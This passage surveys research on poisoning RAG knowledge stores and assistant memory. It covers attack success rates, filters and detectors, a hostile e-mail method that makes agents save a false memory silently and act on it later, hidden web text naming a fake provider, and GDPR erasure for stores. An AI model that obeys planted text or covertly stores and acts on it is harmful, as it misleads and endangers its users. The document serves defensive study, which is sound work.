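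ToxicRAG succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG's method, limited to one text, succeeded on 22–46%.

Lu and colleagues used far smaller stores than Zou and colleagues did. They indexed only the honest passages linked to their 100 questions, then added the 100 planted texts. For Natural Questions that meant 115 to 127 honest passages, so nearly half of the store was false. The false share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO. The experiment is good evidence that a small model will often accept one false text that contradicts the honest ones beside it, but weak evidence that the search would find that text among millions. In a separate HotpotQA test with up to 100,000 honest documents, success changed less with store size than it did for an older one-text attack, but 100,000 is still about 2% of the full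 collection.

The comparison between attacks is also uncertain. ToxicRAG led the best rival by 0 to 11 percentage points in a single run. When Lu and colleagues later ran ToxicRAG on Llama 3 8B with the same default settings, its success rate fell from 88% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA. Two runs of ToxicRAG differed by as much as most of the differences between methods.

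ToxicRAG's results also show that a high search rank alone does not make an attack succeed. On the Natural Questions dataset, a planted text ranked first for 47% of questions with ToxicRAG's method and 90% with PoisonedRAG's, yet ToxicRAG's attack succeeded at least about twice as often. The ranking figures are rough because they count any planted text, including those meant for other questions.

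### Stores that turn text into a graph

Some systems use software to extract statements from every document and build a knowledge graph from them, instead of passing document passages straight to the model. No one enters or checks these statements the way an editor might on Wikidata.

This design weakens the older attacks. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on three such systems, then designed an attack specifically for graphs. Their attacker could place text where the system would collect it, ask the system questions and read its answers, but could not see the store or the model's weights. The table gives average success over three question sets: one about stories, one about medicine, and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer.

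| System | PoisonedRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no graph | 80% | 80% |
| GraphRAG, searching near the entities in the question | 40% | 72% |
| GraphRAG, searching summaries of whole clusters of facts | 11% | 32% |
| LightRAG, searching near the entities | 33% | 65% |
| LightRAG, searching broadly | 27% | 50% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 62% |

Planted facts tend to form a small, isolated group in the graph, which ranks low in a search. This effect is strongest when the system compares the question with summaries of whole clusters, because a few false statements rarely dominate a summary. Even then, KEPo succeeded on about a third of the questions, though on only 10% of those in MuSiQue.

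The choice of model mattered less than the type of search. Chen, Li and colleagues also ran LightRAG with models from Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta. For any given question set and type of search, success rates with the four models differed by less than six percentage points.

### A stress test of search alone

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (November 2026), Sung, Zhou and colleagues tested the search without the model, measuring only whether it returned planted texts. Their two stores, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on nutrition and health), were about the size of a company's document collection. They ran 623 queries and planted five documents for each, or 0.10–0.14% of the store.

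In a search that matched on both keywords and meaning, planting five documents put at least one in the top ten for every SciFact query and 91% of NFCorpus queries. Planting just one did almost as well, at 100% and 89%. The other four mainly pushed genuine documents down the list. On SciFact, nDCG, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how near the top the relevant documents are, fell from 0.465 to 0.328 with one planted document and to 0.183 with five.

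For about 55% of the queries in each store, the top ten results still included a genuine relevant document alongside a planted one. A model given both might answer correctly, so the 91% and 100% figures are not success rates in PoisonedRAG's sense.

Sung and colleagues also varied how much of the question the attacker knew, which provides the best evidence so far on whether an attacker needs the exact question. On the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight significant words, an attacker who knew two of those words, chosen at random, got a planted document into the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. An attacker who can guess the subject of a question may therefore not need its full wording. The NFCorpus queries can't be used to test this because they average only about two and a half significant words, so two words often reveal the whole query.

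### Different meanings of success

Papers define "attack success rate" differently. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reply adopted the claim, and excluded questions to which the system had given the false answer before the attack. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) requires the false answer to be present and the correct one absent. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which proposes two defences, requires only that the search return a planted document.

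Dahal and Xiong show how much the scoring method can change a result. They tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and then asks the model to resolve conflicts, on HotpotQA with one planted text per question. When they searched the replies for the false answer, it appeared in 60 of 100 both with and without the defence. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count was 11 with the defence and 35 without.

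Many of the defended replies mentioned the false claim in order to question it. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 cases in which the defence seemed to have introduced a false answer, and only six endorsed one. When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with human readers in 64 of 69 cases, but it was often unsure.

A stricter test can bring the attack success rate close to zero. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the search returns the planted texts for the intended question and they go undetected. On a specialist security collection, 3 of 50 attacks succeeded. On FEVER, a general fact-checking collection, none did, although the search returned the planted texts every time. The planted texts used security terms that were rare in that store, and the search also returned them for unrelated questions, which would make them easy to detect.

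### Filters

Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents that share too many words with the question, so the model never reads them. At its most lenient setting, the filter stopped every planted document from an attacker who knew the whole question. The score for ordinary search barely fell on SciFact, but it fell by half on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134.

When the attacker knew only four words of the question, the same setting let planted documents through for 78% of SciFact queries and 22% of NFCorpus queries. A much stricter setting cut this to 5% and 0.3%, but search scored below 0.1 on both stores even without an attack, which would make the system almost useless. Reordering the results for variety, another common suggestion, did not reduce exposure.

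Other detectors look at how well each returned passage matches the question, since one planted text may stand out from four honest ones. Dahal and Xiong set two of these detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of honest questions. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted text, and none of the 96 that used five. They probably missed the latter because planted texts filled all five places, leaving no honest passages to stand out from. An attacker who knows about the detector can beat it by planting more texts.

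When Dahal and Xiong tried the simplest defence, adding a warning to the prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence, the model's endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

### TRIS and an attacker who knows it

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on the passages a search returns before they reach the model. The first embeds the passages again with a second, unrelated model and keeps only the largest group of similar ones. The second looks for structural signs of a planted text. The third has a language model answer the question from its weights alone, then drops any passage that clearly contradicts that answer.

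The table shows the results of the first two checks, which are the recommended default for ordinary attacks. Each question had five planted texts, and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote the answers.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers under attack with TRIS | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
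| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

The two checks take about 12 milliseconds per question, but the first works only if the search returns enough passages to group. Munir and colleagues retrieved 50. When the search returned only five, as in PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded on 85–93% of questions despite TRIS.

They then tested an attacker who knew the design of TRIS but not its settings. The attack success rate rose to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Adding the third check cut the Natural Questions rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Attackers who also know the second embedding model or the exact thresholds remain untested. Tests against attackers who know a defence's design are rare in the field, and Xu and colleagues name only RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions.

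The third check also depends on what the model already knows. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten events after the model's training cutoff, and it returned no judgement on any of them. It therefore could not have helped Bob, the director in the ConfusedPilot example, because no model learned his company's jacket sales in training. Operators build stores largely to supply facts of this kind.

### Limiting each source's influence

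RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a single planted passage can't dominate. Xu and colleagues report a proven minimum accuracy of 69–71% on a multiple-choice test and 31–38% on the version without choices, which holds even if the attacker knows the method. The proof assumes that honest passages outweigh planted ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who plants all five retrieved passages.

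In a test by Munir and colleagues with 50 passages, the method needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while the default version of TRIS needed one. In a small trial on Natural Questions, attacks on a simplified copy of RobustRAG at its best setting succeeded 6.7% of the time, but the system answered only 36.7% of the questions correctly.

An operator could also limit how many passages come from any one author or website. With a limit of one, an attacker who planted five texts from a single account would get one place in the top five instead of all of them. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, filling all five places produced 96 false answers out of 100, and filling one produced 60. The limit requires reliable provenance, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. It does nothing against ToxicRAG, which needs only one text per question.

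### Tracing an answer to its source text

When a false answer gets through, the operator needs to find the text that caused it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which does part of this before the model answers. It calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages influences the model's output. If the same influential words recur across several passages, TRACE raises an alarm and lists those words, which are often the planted answer. The calculation needs access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't run it.

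At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught 95–100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small models. It took about one second per question on two of them and about nine seconds on the third. RAGForensics, an earlier method that asks a language model to inspect the passages, took about 5 to 17 seconds.

At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of honest questions. If 100 out of every 100,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would flag about 88 of them along with roughly 13,000 honest questions, or about 150 false alarms for every attack detected. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen before a closer check.

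TRACE measures repetition, and many of its false alarms come from genuine sources that agree with each other. When at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate tripled to 39%. The method was not designed to catch an attacker who plants only one text, which creates no repetition.

### What write access is worth

Almost all of these experiments begin with the planted text already in the store. Lu and colleagues say that whether a real system would grant such access is outside their scope. *ShieldRAG* (2026), a proposed defence, makes the same assumption about open or weakly governed sources. An operator estimating the danger to a real system has to multiply the published success rate by the chance that the text gets into the store and stays there until someone asks the targeted question.

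Researchers also often choose the questions in advance. Xu and colleagues found that 33 of 64 attack studies did so, while the other 31 targeted questions or records that the attacker didn't know beforehand. Only 2 of 56 defence studies covered the second kind of attack. Each question in PoisonedRAG has a single short answer, which makes success easy to count but leaves out most of what people ask a company assistant. Most of the models in these tests were small or several years old, so the success rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

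In an open store such as Wikipedia, a false edit's chance of reaching an AI system depends on how quickly volunteers revert it. An assistant that copies the site once a day has a 1 in 12 chance of picking up an edit that lasts two hours, which cuts PoisonedRAG's 97% attack success rate to about 8%. That is still high because the attacker can try again the next day, and an error on an obscure page may go uncorrected for years. PoisonedRAG cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The open web has no volunteers to revert a false page, so the page enters the store whenever the system collects it.

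In a reviewed store, it depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches nine false documents out of ten. A one-text attack that succeeds 88% of the time would then succeed about 9% of the time. But if rejection has no consequences and the attacker submits ten different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Reviewers can prevent this by recording who submitted each rejected document and blocking accounts that keep trying. This matters more because attacks that plant a single text have succeeded, so a reviewer has only one chance to notice each false claim.

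A closed store keeps strangers out but offers little protection against employees who are allowed to save files in it, or against text that the system collects automatically, such as an assistant's saved memories. Closed stores are also usually small. If a store holds only one or two genuine documents on a subject, a planted one has little competition for a place in the search results. The stores in ToxicRAG and the November stress test held between a hundred and several thousand genuine documents, so they model a department's shared folder fairly well but Wikipedia poorly.

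## Assistant memory: when outside text becomes a stored fact

Only the user and the assistant can write to an assistant's memory, but the assistant does most of the writing and bases some of its notes on e-mails and web pages by strangers. In PoisonedRAG and similar experiments, researchers add the false texts to the store themselves, whereas an attacker targeting memory relies on the assistant to add them.

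### How an assistant writes a memory

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that handles e-mail, calendars and files for its user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it keeps its memory in text files. For each task, the software builds a prompt from some of those files, the user's message, the earlier conversation and whatever the agent's tools return, such as the text of an e-mail. As the model works, it may also add to, revise or delete from the memory files. The model chooses what to keep, and the next task starts from the changed files.

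A note's location determines how often the model reads it. A few core files go into the prompt for every task, so a false statement there can affect any later answer. Other notes enter the prompt only when a search finds them relevant, so a false one may go unused for months.

OpenClaw also works while the user is away. A timer starts the agent at set intervals, for example to check the inbox, and the agent notifies the user only if something meets a condition the user has set. The agent uses the same memory files as in a conversation, so it can save a note based on an e-mail the user hasn't opened.

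### What users can see and change

Commercial assistants give users some control over what they remember. Microsoft (2026) explains where Copilot users can find their saved memories. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) summarises the features of ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

| Product | What it keeps | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions | View the saved memories, remove single entries, or turn the feature off |
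| ChatGPT | Saved memories, and a separate feature that draws on earlier chats | View, edit and delete memories |
| Claude Code | Instruction files for the user and for each project, and notes from sessions | Edit the instruction files; a project's instructions override the user's general ones |

ChatGPT stores a saved memory as an explicit entry that the user can check. It also picks up information implicitly from earlier chats, in which case there may be no single entry to correct. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool with commands for creating, changing, renaming and deleting memories. The model uses these commands to write the memories itself, much as it does in OpenClaw.

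These controls help only people who use them. Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't routinely inspect an agent's memory or follow its tool use, which the chat window normally hides. They didn't survey users, but the assumption is plausible because checking OpenClaw's notes means going through files on the computer where it runs, and reading memory in a database may require special software.

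### One e-mail

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a stranger can use this process. They built MEMGHOST, a method for writing hostile e-mails, and assumed that the attacker can send the victim only one. The attacker knows roughly how such agents are built but can't query the agent or find out whether the message worked.

The researchers wrote 108 cases covering health, money, security, false information and disrupted work. In each case, an agent went through an inbox of ordinary e-mails and one hostile e-mail meant to plant a false memory. In a new session, they asked the agent a question that the false memory should affect. They counted the attack as a complete success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it. They used 52 cases to train the model that wrote the hostile e-mails and the other 56 to test it.

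When the user was away, the attack succeeded completely in 49 of the 56 cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and in 40 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the six models in the study, the success rate was 71–91% when the agent checked the inbox by itself and 21–77% when the user had asked it to. Simple hand-written requests to save a false memory never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

The 21% came from MiniMax-M2.5, which stored the false memory in 98% of those cases but often printed its reasoning in the reply, where the user could read it. Models that keep their reasoning out of the chat are more pleasant to use, but their users have fewer chances to notice a false memory.

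The researchers also tried Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material. It still stored the false data in 49.07% of cases. That equals 53 of 108, so this test apparently included the 52 cases used to train the attacker, which may have raised the rate. The researchers didn't report whether the stored data changed the model's later answers. They tested two other defences as well. A detector that inspected each incoming e-mail missed 92% of the attacks, and one that reviewed everything the agent had done missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's software.

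A much simpler measure was asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. Hermes, in the last row, is another open-source agent.

| Agent | False memory stored, no report requested | Stored, report requested | Complete success, no report requested | Complete success, report requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 95% | 68% | 75% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 34% | 48% | 23% |
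| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 95% | 71% | 20% |
| Hermes with GPT-5.4 | 93% | 88% | 52% | 4% |

The report exposed most attempts but did not prevent them. The false memory was usually still in the store, and the user had to read the report, understand it and delete the entry. Nobody reads the report while the agent is running in the background.

The rates for complete success are probably higher than they would be for false memories in general, because Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases and kept only those in which the false memory, inserted directly, changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. This choice affects the storage rates less. The experiment also leaves out spam filters, since it begins with the e-mail already in the inbox. The researchers reply that a hostile message can come from a colleague's hacked account or through a mailing list, and that a filter which verifies the sender's domain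 doesn't check whether the content should be stored in memory.

### One conversation

Some assistants store whole conversations instead of notes. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, MemoryOS and MemGPT. MemoryOS saves each question with its reply and files the exchanges by topic. To answer a new question, it searches the best-matching topics for relevant exchanges.

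The attacker has one conversation with the assistant and can't read or edit its memory, but needs full access to the model behind it. Anyone can get that access if the model's weights are public. The main tests used a small public model with about 7 billion weights.

The researchers filled the memory with invented conversations on 19 subjects and added one hostile conversation. After more conversations on other subjects, they put about 50 questions on the target subject to the assistant. They ran the whole test ten times. As with planted documents, the success rate is the retrieval rate times the adoption rate:

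MemoryOS: 46.5% × 76.6% ≈ 35.6%

MemGPT: 37.2% × 48.6% ≈ 18.1%

MemoryOS returned the planted record less often over time, for about 61% of first questions on the subject but only about 35% of the first 50. When real conversations from a public collection replaced the invented ones, the attack succeeded on 46% of first questions about health and 41% of those about finance.

The planted reply was an insult, which any user would notice. The experiment therefore shows that one conversation can control a later answer, but not that people would believe a planted falsehood. Text prepared for two families of models failed completely on a third. The researchers also left open whether the attack works on systems that rewrite conversations before storing them.

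Three standard detectors of hostile instructions lowered the MemoryOS figure only from 35.6% to 27–30%. A filter for unusual wording stopped the attack entirely, but it also blocked 72% of harmless memories.

An assistant normally saves a stranger's chat to memory kept for that stranger. An attacker therefore needs a shared memory, or a compromised tool that passes text to the victim's assistant, to plant a bad record in another user's memory. Repairing the tool does not remove the record. *PerMIT* (2026) cites research in which shared memory contaminated other users' sessions even without an attacker.

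### A constructed scenario and a patched product

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a company travel assistant that reads a web page about bad weather. The page contains text, hidden from human visitors, that names "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake provider.

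Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, calls this a concept, not a full attack scenario. His demonstration program contains no language model. It uses fixed patterns to copy the sentences from the page and fixed templates to repeat them to the user. The program illustrates the mechanism clearly but is not evidence of how often a real assistant would save such a note.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a fault that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code. A developer only had to download a project and approve the installation of a package that Claude Code suggested. Hostile content from the package could then reach the assistant's memory and settings and influence its work on other projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic stopped including user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions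 that a model normally gives the most weight.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, released its first top-ten list for AI agents in December 2025, with "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). The Claude Code case was a demonstration, like the laboratory studies, and OWASP does not report that criminals used it.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

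Microsoft's security researchers found attempts outside the laboratory when they examined links to AI assistants that appeared in e-mail traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The companies placed the prompts behind helpful-looking links, such as buttons marked "Summarize with AI". A click opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, typically to summarise a page and remember its publisher as a trusted source.

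All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several of the prompts concerned health or financial advice. Purdue paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to influence its pain alert, whereas a company can add one of these buttons to its site with free software marketed as a way to get cited by chatbots.

The 50 attempts counted in Microsoft's report are different prompts. The count doesn't establish how many people received or clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request, or whether anyone got different advice as a result. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The count also misses website buttons whose links nobody sent by e-mail, so it probably understates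 how many companies have tried this.

### Asking before saving

A user needs to catch a bad note before the assistant starts relying on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains why ordinary defences against hostile instructions are not enough. Such instructions usually have to be in front of the model each time they take effect, but a hostile memory has to be written successfully only once. If a filter catches nine attempts in ten, the tenth stays in the store and can affect answers for months.

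The simplest control is for the assistant to ask the user before it saves anything. This should work well against the summary buttons, because someone who wanted a summary would be surprised by a request to remember the publisher. It works less well for an agent that proposes dozens of notes a day, because people get used to clicking "yes". Zhang and colleagues recommend confirmation only for sensitive notes, so software has to decide which notes are sensitive.

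Faizan proposes a points system for this:

- 30 points for wording such as "for future requests"
- 30 points for a contact or company that the organisation has not dealt with before
- 40 points for contradicting an existing memory
- 20 points for a sensitive subject, such as payments or suppliers

If the assistant already has the company's own travel portal on record, the ABC note scores all 120 points. A genuine announcement that staff must now use a new travel agency would score the same, so the origin of the message has to count as well. Faizan's system also rates the source, and it holds contradictory notes until the user confirms them.

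*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) sorts each proposed memory into accept, review or quarantine, based on how trusted its source is, how many parts of the system it could affect, and whether it would weaken security. The best version made the right decision 91.7% of the time and caught every outside threat that belonged in quarantine. At that accuracy, an agent that proposes 20 memories a day would still have one or two wrongly sorted daily, if its memories resembled those in the test.

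### Recording the source and lowering its standing

Faizan would store each memory with its source, the date, the program that created it and whether the user has confirmed it. The record for the ABC note would show that it came from an unknown web page and that nobody had confirmed it. The user could sort the list by origin and review the entries from unknown sources first.

The summary buttons make the source harder to record because the request arrives in the box where the user normally types, so a simple log would list the user as the source. The software would have to record that a link filled in the text, and treat that text as the website's words.

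A record of a note's source is useful only if it changes how the model treats the note. Anthropic's fix to Claude Code did this by moving memories out of the part of the prompt with the most authority. Wording can also help, since a model has more reason to check "A web page claimed on 17 July that ABC is the official provider" than "ABC is the official provider." But an assistant can lose the attribution when it later condenses its notes. *Always-On Agents* lists preserving provenance as one of five properties that memory should keep through every change.

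Notes should also be checked when the assistant reads them, as Faizan suggests, because some problems become visible only later. A search on the day of the cancelled flight might find warnings about ABC that did not exist when the assistant saved the name.

### Expiry

An assistant could delete unconfirmed notes from outside sources after, say, two weeks. This rule would have removed the ABC note before the user's flight was cancelled. Notes that the user has confirmed, such as one about an allergy, should not expire this way.

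A rule for expiring stored notes has to count from the date each note was saved. Some designs keep notes that the assistant uses often and let the others fade. In such a design, a planted recommendation for a travel provider might come up in every conversation about travel, and each use would keep it stored longer.

Miteski proposes, but hasn't built, a more careful procedure for a personal store. New notes wait in a buffer, and at set intervals the software compares them with each other and with the established notes. One contradictory note can't overturn a well-supported entry, but three that agree with each other may. This protects the user from a single error and still lets the store reflect real changes. But a stranger can send three e-mails as easily as one, so the software would have to check that the notes come from independent sources.

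His design also includes a test that could expose a planted note. The software suspends an entry, repeats the questions that relied on it and compares the results. If the results are at least as good without the entry, the software removes its protected status or archives it.

### Undoing what a bad memory led to

Suppose the travel assistant wrote five notes, and on 17 August the user discovers that ABC is a fraud. The table shows what happens to the notes under three cleanup methods.

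| Note | Based on | Delete only the first note | Restore the copy of 16 July | Follow the recorded links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July: ABC is the official emergency provider | Web page | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| 18 July: user prefers aisle seats | User | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| 20 July: for urgent changes, call ABC and ask for an aisle seat | First two notes | Still wrong | Removed | Rewritten without ABC |
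| 2 August: ABC's number saved as the travel contact | Note of 20 July | Still wrong | Removed | Removed |
| 5 August: user is allergic to nuts | User | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Deleting the first note leaves ABC in two others. Restoring an old copy removes every trace of ABC but also the record of the allergy. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes free software that screens every read and write, blocks or quarantines suspicious entries, and keeps snapshots of the memory that an operator can restore.

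Following the links gives the best result, but it needs a record of which notes the assistant used to write each new one. In OpenClaw, the core files are in the prompt for every task. If the ABC note is in one of them, it could have influenced everything the assistant wrote after 17 July, including the note about the allergy. A strict rule would delete all of that writing, which is no better than restoring the old copy. The assistant could list the notes it used, but the clean-up would depend on that list being accurate. A more practical start is to search for ABC's name and number, then follow the links from each match and have the user review the results.

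*Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works and finds that they deal more with storing and retrieving information than with governing, recovering or giving it up. It calls rollback the rarest capability in the life of a stored record. It also lists rollback as a new target for attack, since someone who can trigger one could restore a false note that the user had deleted.

Rollback also can't undo actions the assistant has taken outside its memory. If the assistant paid ABC a deposit on 3 August, correcting the notes won't return the money. With a log linking the payment to the note that prompted it, the user could at least identify which payment to dispute.

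## Erasing a person's data from a knowledge store

A user can delete a false note from his own assistant's memory, but someone whose illness or address appears in an organisation's store usually has no write permission there and may not know that the store exists. European Union law lets such people have wrong data about themselves corrected and, in certain circumstances, have their data deleted.

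Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has the duty to act.

### Grounds, exceptions and deadlines

Article 17 obliges the controller to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies. This list follows the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities:

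- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase them.
- An online service collected them from a child on the basis of consent.

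A controller may refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would seriously impair public-interest archiving, research or statistics.

Suppose the clinic whose chatbot searches patients' old messages is in the EU. On 3 March a patient, Marta, who has agreed to let the chatbot keep her messages, tells it that she has stopped taking her antidepressant because it made her dizzy. A nurse also enters this in her medical record.

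On 1 September Marta withdraws her consent and asks the clinic to delete everything about the matter. The clinic has to delete the chatbot's copy, since consent was its only basis for keeping it. It can keep the same sentence in the medical record if national law requires clinics to keep such records for a number of years.

The clinic has one month to answer, until 1 October, and can take up to two more months if it tells Marta about the delay. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Marta can appeal to an outside body, unlike the librarians who objected to MeSH headings, who had to complain to the library that had chosen the headings.

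Article 16 gives her a right to rectification. If the chatbot's notes wrongly state that she has stopped taking insulin, she can have this corrected without undue delay, and she can have incomplete data completed. A correction has to reach the same copies a deletion would, because a search can still return an old passage left in the index alongside the new one.

### Who has to act

The clinic may own the store, rent the vector index from a hosting company and buy the language model from a third firm. Marta does not have to work out which of them holds her message. The clinic decided to run the chatbot and chose what to use it for, so it is the controller and has to deal with her request.

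Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains the other roles in its guidance on AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). A company that receives personal data to carry out part of the controller's task is a processor. It works on the controller's behalf, so the clinic can instruct the index host and the model supplier to delete what they hold. But an organisation that receives the data for its own purposes is itself a controller. The AEPD's example is a patient's insurer that receives treatment details from an agent at a health centre.

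A single supplier can have both roles. The AEPD warns that suppliers may use the data they receive for other purposes, such as retraining a language model. A supplier that did this would be choosing the purpose itself and would probably be a controller for that use. An instruction from the clinic might then not be enough, and Marta might need to send the supplier her own request. The AEPD therefore wants the controller to document every data flow, identify the companies involved and establish each one's role before it deploys an agent.

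Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if the person asks. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers using the data about the person's erasure request.

Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Models in the dark* (2026) that the second duty has no equivalent for corrections. A controller that has published a false statement about someone must therefore try to alert unknown reusers when it erases the statement, but not when it corrects it.

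Grasshoff and colleagues, of Karlstad University in Sweden, study these duties for models, not stores. Their title refers to models that other people build from an earlier one without the original supplier or the public being able to trace them. Companies in a chain of such models typically know only the companies directly before and after them. Informing every recipient is nearly impossible when anyone can download a model, and people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. After comparing the law with the available techniques, Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements for models.

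Published stores have the same problem of unknown recipients. The German Wikimedia chapter offers the Wikidata embeddings as a bulk download, and a person whose entry was in the file cannot find out who has it. But a recipient who hears of a deletion can act on it more easily with a store than with a model, because he can remove one row instead of getting a new version that may run to many gigabytes. A publisher could help by posting a list of withdrawn record numbers, which any recipient's software could apply without learning whose records they were.

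### The German guidance on RAG

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, published guidance specifically on retrieval systems in 2025, titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. It covers systems with embeddings and a vector database. The conference generally assumes that one controller runs everything on its own premises, and notes that further questions arise when several operators share the work.

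A person's data protection rights apply to four parts of an AI system with an external knowledge store: the question a user types, the answer, the source documents and the vector database. The Datenschutzkonferenz considers that controllers can usually provide access, correction and deletion for all four. Each database entry has its own address, so staff can delete one person's entry without changing the rest. They can also set entries to expire after a fixed period, as in an ordinary database.

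According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, nobody can reconstruct why a passage's embedding contains particular numbers or what exactly they mean. The clinic's staff therefore can't search the index for numbers that concern Marta. They have to find the passage first and follow its link to the embedding. If somebody has deleted the passage but left the embedding, that link may be gone.

Adding a knowledge store does not change the model. A model that its supplier trained unlawfully remains unlawfully trained, and the Datenschutzkonferenz calls people's rights over data inside language models a largely unsolved problem. Even after someone corrects a file in the store, the model may repeat conflicting information it learned in training. The Datenschutzkonferenz suggests instructing the model to answer only from the sources, which helps but does not guarantee that its answer will reflect the correction.

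The model may also combine a retrieved passage with information from its training about the same person. If Marta were a local politician, the model might connect a message about dizziness with news reports about her, and the answer might not show that it had done so. The clinic has to consider this when designing the system, because deleting the message later can't undo answers that people have already read.

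The Datenschutzkonferenz also advises removing or anonymising personal data that the system doesn't need before splitting documents into passages. For the clinic, this would be the easiest form of erasure, because a chatbot that uses old messages to learn which questions patients ask doesn't need Marta's name and has little need for her exact words.

The guidance describes deletion briefly, as removing the entry from the database and the text from the source documents. A user of the database would then no longer see the data, but several kinds of copy can remain.

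### How organisations handle requests

The EDPB's survey suggests that many organisations would struggle with a much simpler request than Marta's. During 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked controllers how they handle erasure. Nine of the authorities ran formal investigations, and the rest mostly gathered facts. Together, the authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers, from local councils, hospitals, schools, shops, online casinos and others.

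| Recurring problem | Example |
|---|---|
| No written or current procedure | One organisation thought that personal data in e-mails were exempt |
| Too little staff training | Employees fail to recognise a request, so it misses the deadline |
| Too little information for the public | Some organisations refuse without giving a reason |
| Misuse of the exceptions | Some apply an exception automatically, without assessing the case |
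| Unclear retention periods | One organisation applied its longest period to all its data |
| Backups | Many exclude them by default, without justification |
| Weak anonymisation instead of deletion | Some only mask part of the record |

Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The sample is not representative, since each authority chose its own targets and the voluntary surveys had low response rates in some countries. The organisations that answered may well be better prepared than those that didn't.

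Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in two years, so any procedures they had were untested. The EDPB praises organisations that send their staff fake requests to test how they respond. The clinic could do the same by adding an invented patient to every system, requesting her erasure and then searching for her data.

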